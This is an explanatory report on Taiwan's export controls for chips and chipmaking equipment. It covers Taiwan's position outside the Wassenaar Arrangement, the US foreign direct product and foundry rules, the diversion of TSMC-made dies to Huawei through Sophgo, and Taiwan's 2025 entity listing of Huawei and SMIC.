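# Taiwan's export controls on chips outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

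## How Taiwan applies the Wassenaar lists without being a member

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government approval before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, chiefly at TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). Taiwan's controls therefore affect who can build missiles, telephone networks and AI data centres. China is the hardest case because it claims Taiwan as its territory and is also one of Taiwan's largest customers.

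Taiwanese and United States law can both apply to the same shipment. Taiwan's law covers what it calls strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), and US law covers many of the same goods because Taiwanese factories depend on American equipment and software. Taiwan's rules take most of their technical content from international lists, especially those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Taiwan has no part in writing.

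### An agreement that Taiwan cannot join

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 states, established in 1996. It keeps common lists of arms and of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Russia and nearly all of the European Union, but not China. It has no inspectors or court. Members change the lists by consensus, so a single objection can keep an item off. Each member then writes the lists into its own law and decides which exports to approve. Three other bodies work in much the same way for narrower fields: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons.

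Taiwan lost its place in the United Nations in 1971 and with it, according to Kassenova (2011), in *A 'Black Hole' in the Global Nonproliferation Regime*, any right to be considered for membership of the four bodies. Taiwan can still copy the lists, but it has no vote on their contents and does not receive the confidential information members share about suspicious buyers, worrying new products and licences they have refused. If Germany refuses a licence for a sale to a buyer who then tries a supplier in Taiwan, Taiwanese officials may not know about the refusal.

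Taiwanese officials told Hanham, Dill and colleagues (2017), in *Taiwan's Export Control System*, that exclusion also makes it harder to persuade domestic industry to comply. Managers at many small and medium-sized firms thought that controls lost them business and that China would export whatever Taiwan withheld.

US help partly makes up for Taiwan's lack of membership. Taiwan joined a US State Department training programme for export control and border security in 2007, according to *無形技術移轉暨滴水不漏管制工作坊*, a Taiwanese delegation's report on a workshop in Seoul (白, 陳 and colleagues, 2024). The programme pays for courses in permit review, enforcement and border interdiction. Taiwanese officials also meet Wassenaar staff at open events, such as the 2024 Asian Export Control Seminar in Japan, described in *出席 113 年「第 30 屆亞洲出口管制研討會」報告* (李 and 黃, 2024). Such contact is useful, but it does not replace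 routine notice of export permits that other countries have refused.

### From Article 13 to the control lists

American pressure also shaped the law. According to Hanham and colleagues, the United States opened talks with Taiwan in 1988, and Taiwan promised to follow the guidelines of COCOM, the Western bloc's Cold War export-control committee. Taiwan passed its Foreign Trade Act in 1993, started the SHTC system in 1995, and adopted the lists of Wassenaar and the three related bodies in 1998.

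The Act starts from free trade. Article 11 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) leaves exports unrestricted unless a treaty, national defence, public health or some similar ground justifies a limit. Article 13 makes the exception for SHTC and imposes three duties:

- Nobody may export SHTC without authorisation.
- Once Taiwan has issued an import document for such goods, nobody may change the importer or divert the goods to a third country without authorisation.
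- Traders must declare the intended use and the end user truthfully, and may not change either without authorisation.

Under Article 13, the ministry announces which goods count as SHTC and which destinations are restricted areas, where stricter rules and criminal penalties apply. The ministry can add to a list by public notice, without a vote in the legislature. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), last amended on 31 October 2023, set out the procedure. The ministry's International Trade Administration (until 2023 the Bureau of Foreign Trade) runs the system and issues the export permits.

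Taiwan adopted the European Union's dual-use list and Common Military List in 2009. The dual-use list already merges the decisions of Wassenaar and related bodies into one numbered catalogue, so Taiwan doesn't have to combine them itself. The ministry's notice in force in 2022, *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022), adds three lists for sensitive goods bound for North Korea, Iran and Russia.

Since 2004 Taiwan has also had a catch-all control, because no list can name everything that a weapons programme might buy. It requires a permit for an unlisted item if the end use or end user may serve the production or development of nuclear, biological, chemical, missile or other military weapons. The 2022 notice lists eight circumstances that raise this suspicion. One is that the buyer appears on the SHTC entity list, Taiwan's list of foreign parties to whom controlled exports need a permit, or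 that the ministry has warned the exporter about the buyer. Six others are a customer who will not name the end user, a product that does not fit the customer's business, unusual payment terms, refusal of routine installation or training, a freight forwarder as the final recipient, and an unexplained shipping route. The last covers anything else abnormal about the deal.

### What an exporter must establish

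An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The item comes first because the lists define controlled goods by technical parameters, so two machines of the same type can be treated differently. A company unsure whether its product is listed can ask the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a state-backed laboratory, to classify it. If the item is unlisted and neither the user nor the use triggers the catch-all control, a registered firm needs no SHTC permit.

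Otherwise the firm applies to the International Trade Administration. Under Article 16 of the regulations, it submits the application form, the transaction documents and proof of end use. The proof can be a certificate from the importing country's government or a written assurance from the foreign importer or end user. If the firm submits a written assurance, the main evidence of what happens to the goods may come from the buyer.

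If imported goods need the original exporting country's approval for re-export, Article 17 normally requires the Taiwanese permit applicant to submit that approval too. A Taiwanese company reselling an American machine abroad may therefore need a US licence before Taiwan will consider a permit.

Review time depends on the buyer. The flow chart from the International Trade Administration (貿易署), *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024), allows three working days for an ordinary case. Review takes longer if an application involves the North Korean or Iranian lists, a party on the SHTC entity list or a separate watch list, or a buyer who raises doubts for another reason. The agency responsible for that type of product then has ten working days to judge whether the stated use fits the goods, and Taiwan's missions abroad, or other agencies, have fifteen working days to check the buyer. The International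 Trade Administration collects these opinions and those of an American unit that assists with checks, and difficult cases go to a meeting of several agencies.

A normal permit lasts six months and can cover several shipments. It can run for two years if the destination belongs to all four control bodies, or if the exporter has shipped SHTC to the same importer in a non-restricted area at least five times in the past six months. Companies with an approved internal compliance programme can get a three-year permit covering many buyers and countries.

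### How the law treats China

Some accounts say that Taiwan took China off its restricted areas in 2012; others still count China among them. The 2022 notice shows why both versions circulate. It names six restricted areas: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, mainland China, Sudan and Syria. It then confines the restriction on China to twelve categories of equipment for making semiconductor wafers:

- lithography equipment, photoresist coaters, photoresist developers and photoresist strippers
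- etching machines, deposition equipment, ion implanters and rapid thermal processing machines
- chemical mechanical polishers, cleaning equipment, dryers and electron microscopes

All other SHTC bound for China follow the rules for non-restricted areas. The 2012 change, which Hanham and colleagues describe as a removal, therefore kept China on the list but narrowed the restriction to chipmaking tools. A January 2026 guide by the accountants Ernst & Young, 安永 (2026), gives the same six areas and the same limit for China.

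A listed chip still needs a permit to go to China, even though China is a "non-restricted" area for chips. But the exporter can use easier procedures, including a two-year permit for regular shipments to one importer, and a breach has milder consequences. The transit rules are looser still, because Article 13 requires permission for designated SHTC passing through Taiwan's ports or bonded warehouses only if they are going to a restricted area. As the notice is worded, foreign-made chips crossing Taiwan on their way to China do not need this permission, but a foreign-made etching machine does.

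### Crimes and fines

Breaches involving restricted areas are crimes under Article 27, punishable by up to five years in prison or short-term detention, a fine of up to NT$3 million (about US$92,500), or both. Equivalent breaches involving other areas carry only administrative penalties under Article 27-2.

| Breach | Criminal offence (Article 27) | Administrative penalty only (Article 27-2) |
|---|---|---|
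| Export without a permit | To a restricted area | To any other area |
| Diversion before arrival, after Taiwan has issued an import document | To a restricted area | To any other third country, or a change of importer |
| Unauthorised change of use or end user after import | For producing or developing weapons | For any other purpose |

The administrative penalties are a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, a trading ban of one month to one year, or loss of the firm's registration as a trader. Under Article 27-1, a criminal breach also leads to a trading ban or loss of registration. The offender's employer faces the criminal fine too.

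The ministry's English translation mistranslates the last row. It describes the administrative breach as a change of use towards weapons, which would make it identical to the crime. In the Chinese original, 總統府's *貿易法增訂第十七條之一條文；並修正第十五條、第十七條及第二十七條至第二十八條條文* (2019), the administrative penalty applies if the new use is *not* for weapons.

Using false papers or other fraud to obtain a permit breaches a separate provision, Article 17. The penalty under Article 28 is a warning, a fine in the same range or a trading ban.

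### An etching machine for a Chinese factory

Suppose a Taiwanese company wants to sell an etching machine, which cuts circuit patterns into a wafer, to a chip factory in China. The company checks the machine's specifications against the dual-use list and finds a matching entry, so the machine is SHTC. Etching machines are among the twelve categories, so for this sale China is a restricted area.

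The company then looks up the factory's owner. If it is SMIC, the Chinese foundry that Taiwan put on its entity list in June 2025, the application takes the slower route. If the owner is unlisted and nothing about the order looks odd, the application should take three working days, according to the flow chart. Either way, the company must file the contract papers and an assurance of end use. It must also include a US approval if it imported the machine from the United States and US rules require one. It cannot use the simplified paperwork for small or temporary exports, which Article 18 allows only for non-restricted areas.

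Shipping the machine without a permit would be a crime under Article 27, but shipping a listed chip to the same buyer without a permit would be only an administrative breach under Article 27-2.

An older etching machine that matches no entry on the list would normally need no permit. But if the buyer is on the entity list, the catch-all control makes the machine SHTC. Read literally, the notice then makes it a crime to export the machine to China without a permit, because it defines the twelve categories by type of machine and sets no performance level.

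### The record of enforcement

Outside assessments have mostly judged Taiwan's export controls by how well they prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In 2011, Kassenova described Taiwan as an "outsider" that had voluntarily built a strong legal framework but enforced it weakly. In the most serious case Kassenova describes, the trading company Royal Team Corporation shipped workstation computers for precision machinery to North Korea fourteen times in 2006 and 2007, for use in its missile and nuclear programmes. Those responsible received minimum sentences, all suspended. Kassenova also found weak controls on goods in transit and on technology that leaves the country by e-mail or conversation.

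Six years later Hanham and colleagues, working for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, called the system "strong, modern" and thought its failings similar to those of other trading economies of its size. They identified 25 enforcement cases involving Taiwanese people or companies between 2003 and 2016. They found no unprosecuted weapons-related trade when they searched sources including the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore company records. These findings are only modestly reassuring, because all 25 cases had ended in prosecution, in Taiwan or abroad, and so are weak evidence of how much went undetected. The enforcement officers were also the officials most reluctant to talk to the researchers.

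They complained mainly about penalties. At the time, the maximum criminal fine was NT$1.5 million and the maximum administrative fine was NT$300,000, and authorities often commuted fines. The 2019 amendment raised both limits to NT$3 million but left the maximum prison term at five years.

Prosecutors have continued to bring cases. Taiwan's High Court (臺灣高等法院) dismissed appeals by prosecutors and the defendant, GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the computer maker Gigabyte, against a January 2023 judgment under the Foreign Trade Act. The case arose from the conduct of a sales manager who could approve orders of up to 100 units without further sign-off. The court held that the company had a duty to set up compliance procedures, train its staff and audit its exports. In October 2026 prosecutors in New Taipei charged ten people over an alleged scheme to send controlled military-grade chips made by two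 US firms to China through Hong Kong, according to Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026).

### One revision of the lists, from draft to law

The ministry reviews the dual-use and military lists every year. On 17 November 2025 it proposed adding 18 items in three groups: advanced 3D printing equipment, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers. The Taipei Times reported that the semiconductor group included certain CMOS chips (the standard type of integrated circuit), low-temperature cooling systems, scanning electron microscopes and equipment for testing wafers at low temperature. Several of these are also relevant to quantum computers, since many designs work only close to absolute zero.

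Companies had 60 days to comment, until the middle of January 2026. The ministry then had to review the draft again and issue a final notice. According to Global Trade Alert's *Update of dual-use goods and technology list and general military goods list*, the ministry approved the revision in February, and the new permit requirement took effect on 11 February 2026, a little under three months after the proposal.

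The EU list looks like the immediate model for the ministry's proposal, although an official told the Taipei Times that the ministry had consulted Wassenaar, its three sister bodies and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and did not mention the EU. Taiwan has based its own list on the EU's since 2009, and a new EU version came into force on 15 November 2025, two days before Taiwan's proposal. Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025) explains that the new version added controls on quantum systems, semiconductors and high-performance electronics. The link between the proposal and the EU list is inferred from their timing and subject, and an item-by-item comparison could overturn it.

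*Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, a notice on a University of Liège website, says that the EU update covered risks on which the control bodies could not agree unanimously but which EU governments endorsed. If the notice is right, Taiwan adopted those additions by copying the EU list and now controls some goods that Wassenaar does not.

### Why the lists leave out American limits on AI chips

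The United States began restricting AI chips by computing performance in October 2022, acting alone through its own regulations. Every Wassenaar member, including Russia, would have to agree before those limits could enter the Wassenaar lists, and a country that copies the lists adopts only the controls that members have agreed on. The EU list can go further, as it did in 2025, but only as far as EU governments choose.

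Taiwan's lists have long covered some chips. Integrated circuits made up 93 per cent of Taiwan's SHTC exports by value in 2015, about US$9.2 billion. Some AI servers may also meet an older entry for high-performance computers, which uses a different measure. The copied lists lack the American threshold, as the government's recent plans confirm. In June 2026 it was considering a control on AI chips above a set level of computing power, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TechNews 科技新報's *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026). In October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed plans to add AI servers and the latest chips to the list to match US rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The ministry was still drafting the change on 7 December 2026, according to 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026).

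The catch-all control does not close the gap because it is aimed at weapons, whereas American policy treats computing power itself as the danger. A Chinese cloud company that orders AI servers for a commercial data centre, names itself as the user, pays the market price and accepts installation shows none of the warning signs. Unless that company is on the entity list, Taiwanese law does little to restrict the sale, however powerful the chips.

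## US rules on TSMC and the dies found in Huawei processors

US law covers much of what Taiwan's lists leave out. It has barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a licence since 2020, and from making the most powerful AI chips for Chinese customers without one since 2022. Even so, TSMC made millions of dies, ordered by a Chinese design company called Sophgo, that probably went into Huawei's AI processors. A die is one piece of silicon carrying a circuit, and a processor package can hold several.

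### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Export laws mostly apply to goods leaving the country that passed them, but the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad. It covers a foreign-made chip that is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, so TSMC's advanced chips meet this test even when the designer, the factory and the buyer are all outside the United States. Taiwan now plans to align its own controls with the rule.

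A chip that meets the test does not always need a licence, because the requirement also depends on who will receive the chip and what it can do. The United States has written several versions of the rule for different targets.

One version of the foreign direct product rule is aimed at Huawei. In May 2019 the United States put the company on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that may receive items under US jurisdiction only with a licence. TSMC could keep supplying Huawei at first, because most chips made in Taiwan were outside US jurisdiction. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, extended the rule to chips made to Huawei's designs. In August 2020 BIS widened it to cover other chips made with US technology if Huawei was a party to the deal. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September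 2020, when the grace period for existing orders ended.

Another version, from October 2022, covers AI chips according to their performance. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 after learning that some chips outside them could train AI models almost as well, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recounts. The measure is called total processing performance:

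total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. Under the 2023 limits, that score put a data-centre chip in the most tightly controlled class. A score of 1,600 was enough if the chip had high performance relative to its area.

### What TSMC had to check before taking an order

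TSMC had to find out whether Huawei or another listed company was behind an order, whether the customer was Chinese, and whether the finished chip would exceed the performance limits. It could look up the customer's name and headquarters, but it relied heavily on the customer for information about the chip's performance.

In October 2023 BIS issued Red Flag 19, a warning sign for foundries. Under it, a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory placed beside the processor) probably needed a licence, whatever the customer said about its performance. A foundry that saw this combination had to investigate and, if doubts remained, ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

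By January 2025 BIS had concluded that its guidance was inadequate, for several reasons:

- Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits, and Red Flag 19 gave foundries no help with those.
- A customer could order a die just under the transistor threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product.
- Contracts could forbid a foundry to analyse the customer's design file.
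- Even with the file, performance could be hard to judge.

The packaging problem matters most for the Huawei case. Packagers add the high-bandwidth memory after the foundry has made the die, so a foundry that ships unpackaged dies may never see the memory, which is half of the warning sign.

### The Sophgo orders

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, then the most advanced AI processor that any Chinese company was mass-producing, and found a die made by TSMC. Anonymous sources told Reuters that TSMC notified the Commerce Department and stopped shipments to Sophgo, whose chip matched the die (*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, carried by Claims Journal).

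Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. The US House Select Committee on China (2026) calls it a "front company" that ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them. No court has publicly ruled on either account. The matching design is strong evidence that Sophgo's order and Huawei's processor were connected, but it does not show who at Sophgo knew of the connection or how the dies reached Huawei.

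In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nanometres or below to China if they could be used for AI. The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers are more advanced. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can give such an order by letter to one company, without first publishing a general rule. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the US Entity List. Taiwan did not add Huawei to its own entity list until that June.

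In October 2025, after the shipments had stopped, TechInsights reported that it had still found TSMC-made dies in samples of a newer Huawei processor, the Ascend 910C. TSMC replied that they appeared to be the same kind of die that TechInsights had examined a year earlier, and not more recent production. That would be consistent with a stockpile, since dies keep well and a company with enough of them can continue assembling processors long after its supplier stops shipping.

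### How many processors the dies could make

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in early 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Its figure came from unnamed sources. In April 2025 Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. Reuters did not explain how Heim arrived at the number.

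The Ascend 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. CSIS's industry sources thought that about three quarters of 910Cs survived packaging.

| Estimate | Dies | If all became 910Bs | If all became 910Cs | 910Cs if a quarter fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | over 2 million | over 2 million | over 1 million | over 750,000 |
| Heim | nearly 3 million | nearly 3 million | nearly 1.5 million | about 1.1 million |

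These figures are upper limits for each estimate, because Huawei also needed enough high-bandwidth memory and probably used some of the dies in each model. The two estimates differ by up to half, but either would mean a very large failure of export controls. Even under the lower estimate, Huawei would have enough dies for about 750,000 of its best processors after packaging losses.

The House committee values the wafers at roughly $500 million, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. That is about $170 a die for three million dies.

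### The investigation and the possible penalty

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Its sources based the figure on US regulations, which allow a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, or $1 billion using the committee's figure of $500 million.

The maximum fine is a poor guide to what TSMC would pay, because BIS sometimes imposes it and sometimes settles for far less. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over about $126 million of goods, which is the maximum of twice their value. But in 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate settled for $300 million over more than $1.1 billion of drives shipped to Huawei, about 27 per cent of their value. On $500 million of wafers, Seagate's rate would give a fine of about $135 million and Applied Materials' rate would give $1 billion.

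BIS usually opens a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives it 30 days to respond. BIS had taken no public action by the time of Reuters' report in April 2025, and in August 2026 the House committee still described the penalty as "potential". The delay may reflect politics as well as law. TSMC had announced in March 2025 that it would invest a further $100 billion in the United States, and the US and Taiwanese governments were renegotiating their trade relations. However, Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, had told senators at a confirmation hearing that the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern".

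### What TSMC knew and could have known

TSMC says it is committed to obeying the law and is cooperating with the Commerce Department. In its annual report for 2024, it said that a foundry's place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final use and user of its chips, so it cannot fully ensure that nobody diverts them.

TSMC can reasonably answer the charge that it supplied Huawei by saying that its customer was Sophgo, because the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule depends on "knowledge". However, US regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts or wilful avoidance of them. TSMC would have to show that it had not ignored obvious signs.

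Heim criticises TSMC on different grounds. Heim argues that the design was plainly for AI, so TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion to Huawei. On this view, it hardly matters whether TSMC suspected Huawei's involvement, and its point about the final user does not answer the criticism. TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese, so the remaining question is whether it should have recognised that the chip exceeded the performance limits.

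TSMC's better defence is a BIS statement from January 2025 that the existing lists, red flags and technical guidance had "not fully ensured" that foundries could tell whether a chip exceeded the limits. But TSMC is the world's most experienced foundry, and even under the old guidance it should have asked hard questions about a large data-centre die ordered by a little-known Chinese firm. How damaging the case is depends on what TSMC's engineers saw and what Sophgo told them, neither of which is public.

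### The foundry rule of January 2025

Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres, unless one of several exceptions applies. Before then, a foundry could treat a chip as uncontrolled unless something suggested otherwise. *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the presumption covers logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, whose channels rise above the surface of the silicon. That includes far more than AI chips, such as many processors for phones and cars.

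BIS chose measures that a customer cannot easily misstate. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it can check the number of transistors with the company that packages the chip. A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in these ways:

- **An approved designer.** BIS has vetted the company that designed the chip and put it on a public list.
- **An authorised designer.** The company has its headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the United States, and is neither located in nor owned from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It must also give the foundry a vetting form, which the foundry passes to BIS.
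- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Packaging by an approved company.** A packager on a BIS list confirms the same thing.

The definition of authorised designers, as quoted by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, includes companies from two country groups and from Taiwan, which is named separately. One of the groups is based on membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, from which Taiwan is excluded, so BIS added Taiwan by name.

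Authorised status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have kept it for only 180 days after applying for full approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications.

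CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* treats the foundry rule as a response to the diversion of TSMC's chips to Huawei. The rule would have made Sophgo's orders much harder to place. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been an authorised designer, and approval would have required a review by BIS. Otherwise, TSMC or an approved packager would have had to confirm the finished product's transistor count, which closes the loophole of sending bare dies elsewhere for packaging. A Chinese designer could still have an advanced chip made without a licence if the transistor count stayed below 30 billion.

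### The dispute over whether the rule still applied

The foundry rule depended on the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued the same week. The Diffusion Rule introduced a licence requirement for sending advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and the foundry rule specified which chips TSMC had to presume were in that class. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not explain what this meant for foundries.

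A foundry could have read the announcement as permission to ship. Presuming that a die is an AI chip has no practical effect if AI chips can be sent to the destination country without a licence. On that reading, TSMC might have sent unpackaged dies to an unvetted designer outside China without the checks written after the Sophgo case.

In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China need licences for advanced chips even when the receiving unit is in another country (Tolomia 2026, Quartz). This helps when the foundry knows who owns its customer, but does much less against a front company that hides its Chinese owner.

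John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee, wrote to Kessler on 6 August 2026 asking BIS to state that the foundry rule was still in force. He proposed either new guidance or a formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule, with a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packagers. To the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the foundry rule since it took effect. Moolenaar was concerned that another foundry might not, or might use the ambiguity about the rule's status as a defence if BIS later tried to impose a penalty.

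### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule that November, in a regulation mainly about Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centres. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the worldwide licence requirement but kept the presumption for advanced logic chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's guide, the regulation also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. An AI chip from TSMC can therefore be under US jurisdiction wherever it goes, even if shipping it to its first destination requires no licence.

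BIS restored licence requirements for three groups of countries that include China and Russia, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. It also barred designers from using the packaging exceptions if they or their ultimate parent are located in any of these countries. The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, writes that the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up shell companies in South-East Asia, splitting a design into pieces below the transistor limit, and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them.

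| Way to overcome the presumption | Chinese-owned designer from January 2025 | Chinese-owned designer since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | Only if BIS approves | Only if BIS approves |
| Authorised designer | Not available | Not available |
| Packaging by the foundry, under 30 billion transistors | Available | Closed |
| Packaging by an approved company, under 30 billion transistors | Available | Closed |

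A Chinese designer that wants a chip made at 16 nanometres or below now needs BIS to approve the company or license the export, however modest the chip. The packaging exceptions still apply to designers elsewhere, so a Chinese company could try to use a front company in a country outside the affected groups. Stopping this depends largely on finding out who owns the customer, and the new rule requires foreign foundries to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership or control from China and other embargoed countries.

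TSMC responded at once. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) cites sources who say the company is halting some work at 16 nanometres and below for Chinese designers unless they obtain US licences, and is widening its checks on customers' ownership. The sources expect most Chinese designers to be left with 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC has said only that it knows of the rules and will comply where they apply.

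The halt also affects products that have little to do with AI. Foundries have made chips at 16 and 14 nanometres for about a decade, and Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, warns of disruption to chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. BIS has accepted this disruption in exchange for a test that does not rely on the customer's word. It could still revise the rule, which is interim and open to comment from companies until 19 January 2027.

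## Taiwan's entity list and the addition of Huawei and SMIC in June 2025

Taiwan added Huawei to its SHTC entity list in June 2025, so exports to the company need a permit. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei almost five years earlier because of US law. For advanced chips, the listing largely repeated American rules. It mattered more for Taiwanese firms selling materials, parts and machinery to Chinese chip factories.

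### How the list works

The entity list's legal basis is Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act. The International Trade Administration (國際貿易署, 2026) meets regularly with other agencies to review names, then publishes the changes. It works mainly from the sanctions and control lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries. This gives Taiwan some benefit from other governments' investigations, which it otherwise misses because it is outside the export control bodies. The resulting list is very mixed, and AP's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to export control list* (2025) notes that it includes the Taliban and al-Qaeda.

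Exporters can still apply for a permit to ship to a listed company, and customs officers stop shipments that don't have one. But the application goes through the slower review, in which the first checks can take 15 working days. According to a flow chart from the International Trade Administration (貿易署), a meeting of several agencies on a disputed case adds 10 working days, and a case that raises policy questions can go to a further group for another 15. An application that went through every stage would take about 40 working days, assuming the first checks run at the same time.

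The flow chart's test for refusing a permit is whether the export carries a risk of weapons proliferation. This test fits Huawei poorly, because a drum of cleaning fluid for a commercial chip factory may help China make better AI processors without contributing to any identifiable weapon. The policy review presumably lets officials refuse such a sale anyway, but the chart sets no criteria for that review.

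Listing a buyer also removes some permit exemptions. Under Article 15 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' regulations, exporters can send SHTC worth less than NT$300,000 to the United States or Japan without a permit, and companies with an approved compliance programme can send larger amounts. Both exemptions apply only if the exporter has checked that the buyer is not on the entity list.

### Does a listing cover every product?

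Press reports in June 2025 disagreed about which exports to Huawei and SMIC would need approval. The Star's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei, SMIC to export control list* said Taiwanese companies would need approval to export "any products" to the two companies. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) said they would need a permit for "controlled items", which sounds much narrower.

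The ministry's 2022 notice supports the broad reading. Under its catch-all control, any one of eight warning signs makes an unlisted product a strategic high-tech commodity (SHTC), and one of those signs is that the buyer is on the entity list. This applies even if the exporter has no other reason to suspect a weapons link.

A Taiwanese company that sells ordinary screws to Huawei needs an SHTC permit, even though screws are not on any control list. MLex's wording is technically right, because selling to a listed buyer makes the screws a controlled item, but a reader could easily conclude that screws were exempt. The trade agency's training slides, *戰略性高科技貨品(Strategic High-Tech Commodities, SHTC)輸出入規定暨實務* (經濟部國際貿易局, 2018), also present the entity list as part of the catch-all control.

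The catch-all clause does have one important limit. It refers to exported goods, and does not mention services.

### The update of 10 June 2025

The International Trade Administration published the new names on 10 June 2025. Some accounts date the update to 15 June because Bloomberg reported it and the ministry confirmed it that day. The update added 601 entries from Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar, China and elsewhere, bringing the total to 10,844, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025). The additions included Huawei, SMIC and some of their subsidiaries.

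The ministry said it listed every entity in the batch to prevent arms proliferation and protect national security. TVBS News' *Chinese tech giants face Taiwan export restrictions* (2025) reported a more pointed accusation, that the companies were involved in "military expansion activities". This is probably a mistranslation of 武擴, the ministry's Chinese abbreviation for weapons proliferation, which it routinely uses for everyone on the list.

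According to Focus Taiwan, Bloomberg described the purpose as limiting the two companies' ability to develop advanced AI chips. The timing fits, because the update came eight months after TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei processor. This purpose is also compatible with the entity list's language about weapons, because Taiwan had no control based on computing power and the list was the tool available.

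AP reported that neither Huawei nor SMIC commented at first. WorldECR also received no immediate reply from either company (*Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list*, 2025).

### What changed for Taiwanese suppliers

Chip companies were already following US listings. In April 2021 the United States put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List, and a Taipei-based chipmaker halted orders from one of them. Taiwan's government said the island's chip companies would obey the American rules, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says its chip firms will adhere to new U.S. rules* (2021).

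Even for chips, Taiwan's own permit requirement has some value. Taiwanese customs officers can now hold a shipment to Huawei under Taiwan's law, whereas American officials cannot stop cargo at a Taiwanese port. The permit requirement would also remain if the United States relaxed its policy or granted a licence.

The listings have a larger effect on goods that US law may not cover. The US foreign direct product rule covers TSMC's advanced chips, but it may not cover chemicals, pumps or pipes made in Taiwan, and many such goods are too ordinary to appear on Taiwan's control lists. SMIC's listing is therefore more important than Huawei's, because SMIC runs factories and has to keep buying these supplies, whereas Huawei wanted finished chips from TSMC.

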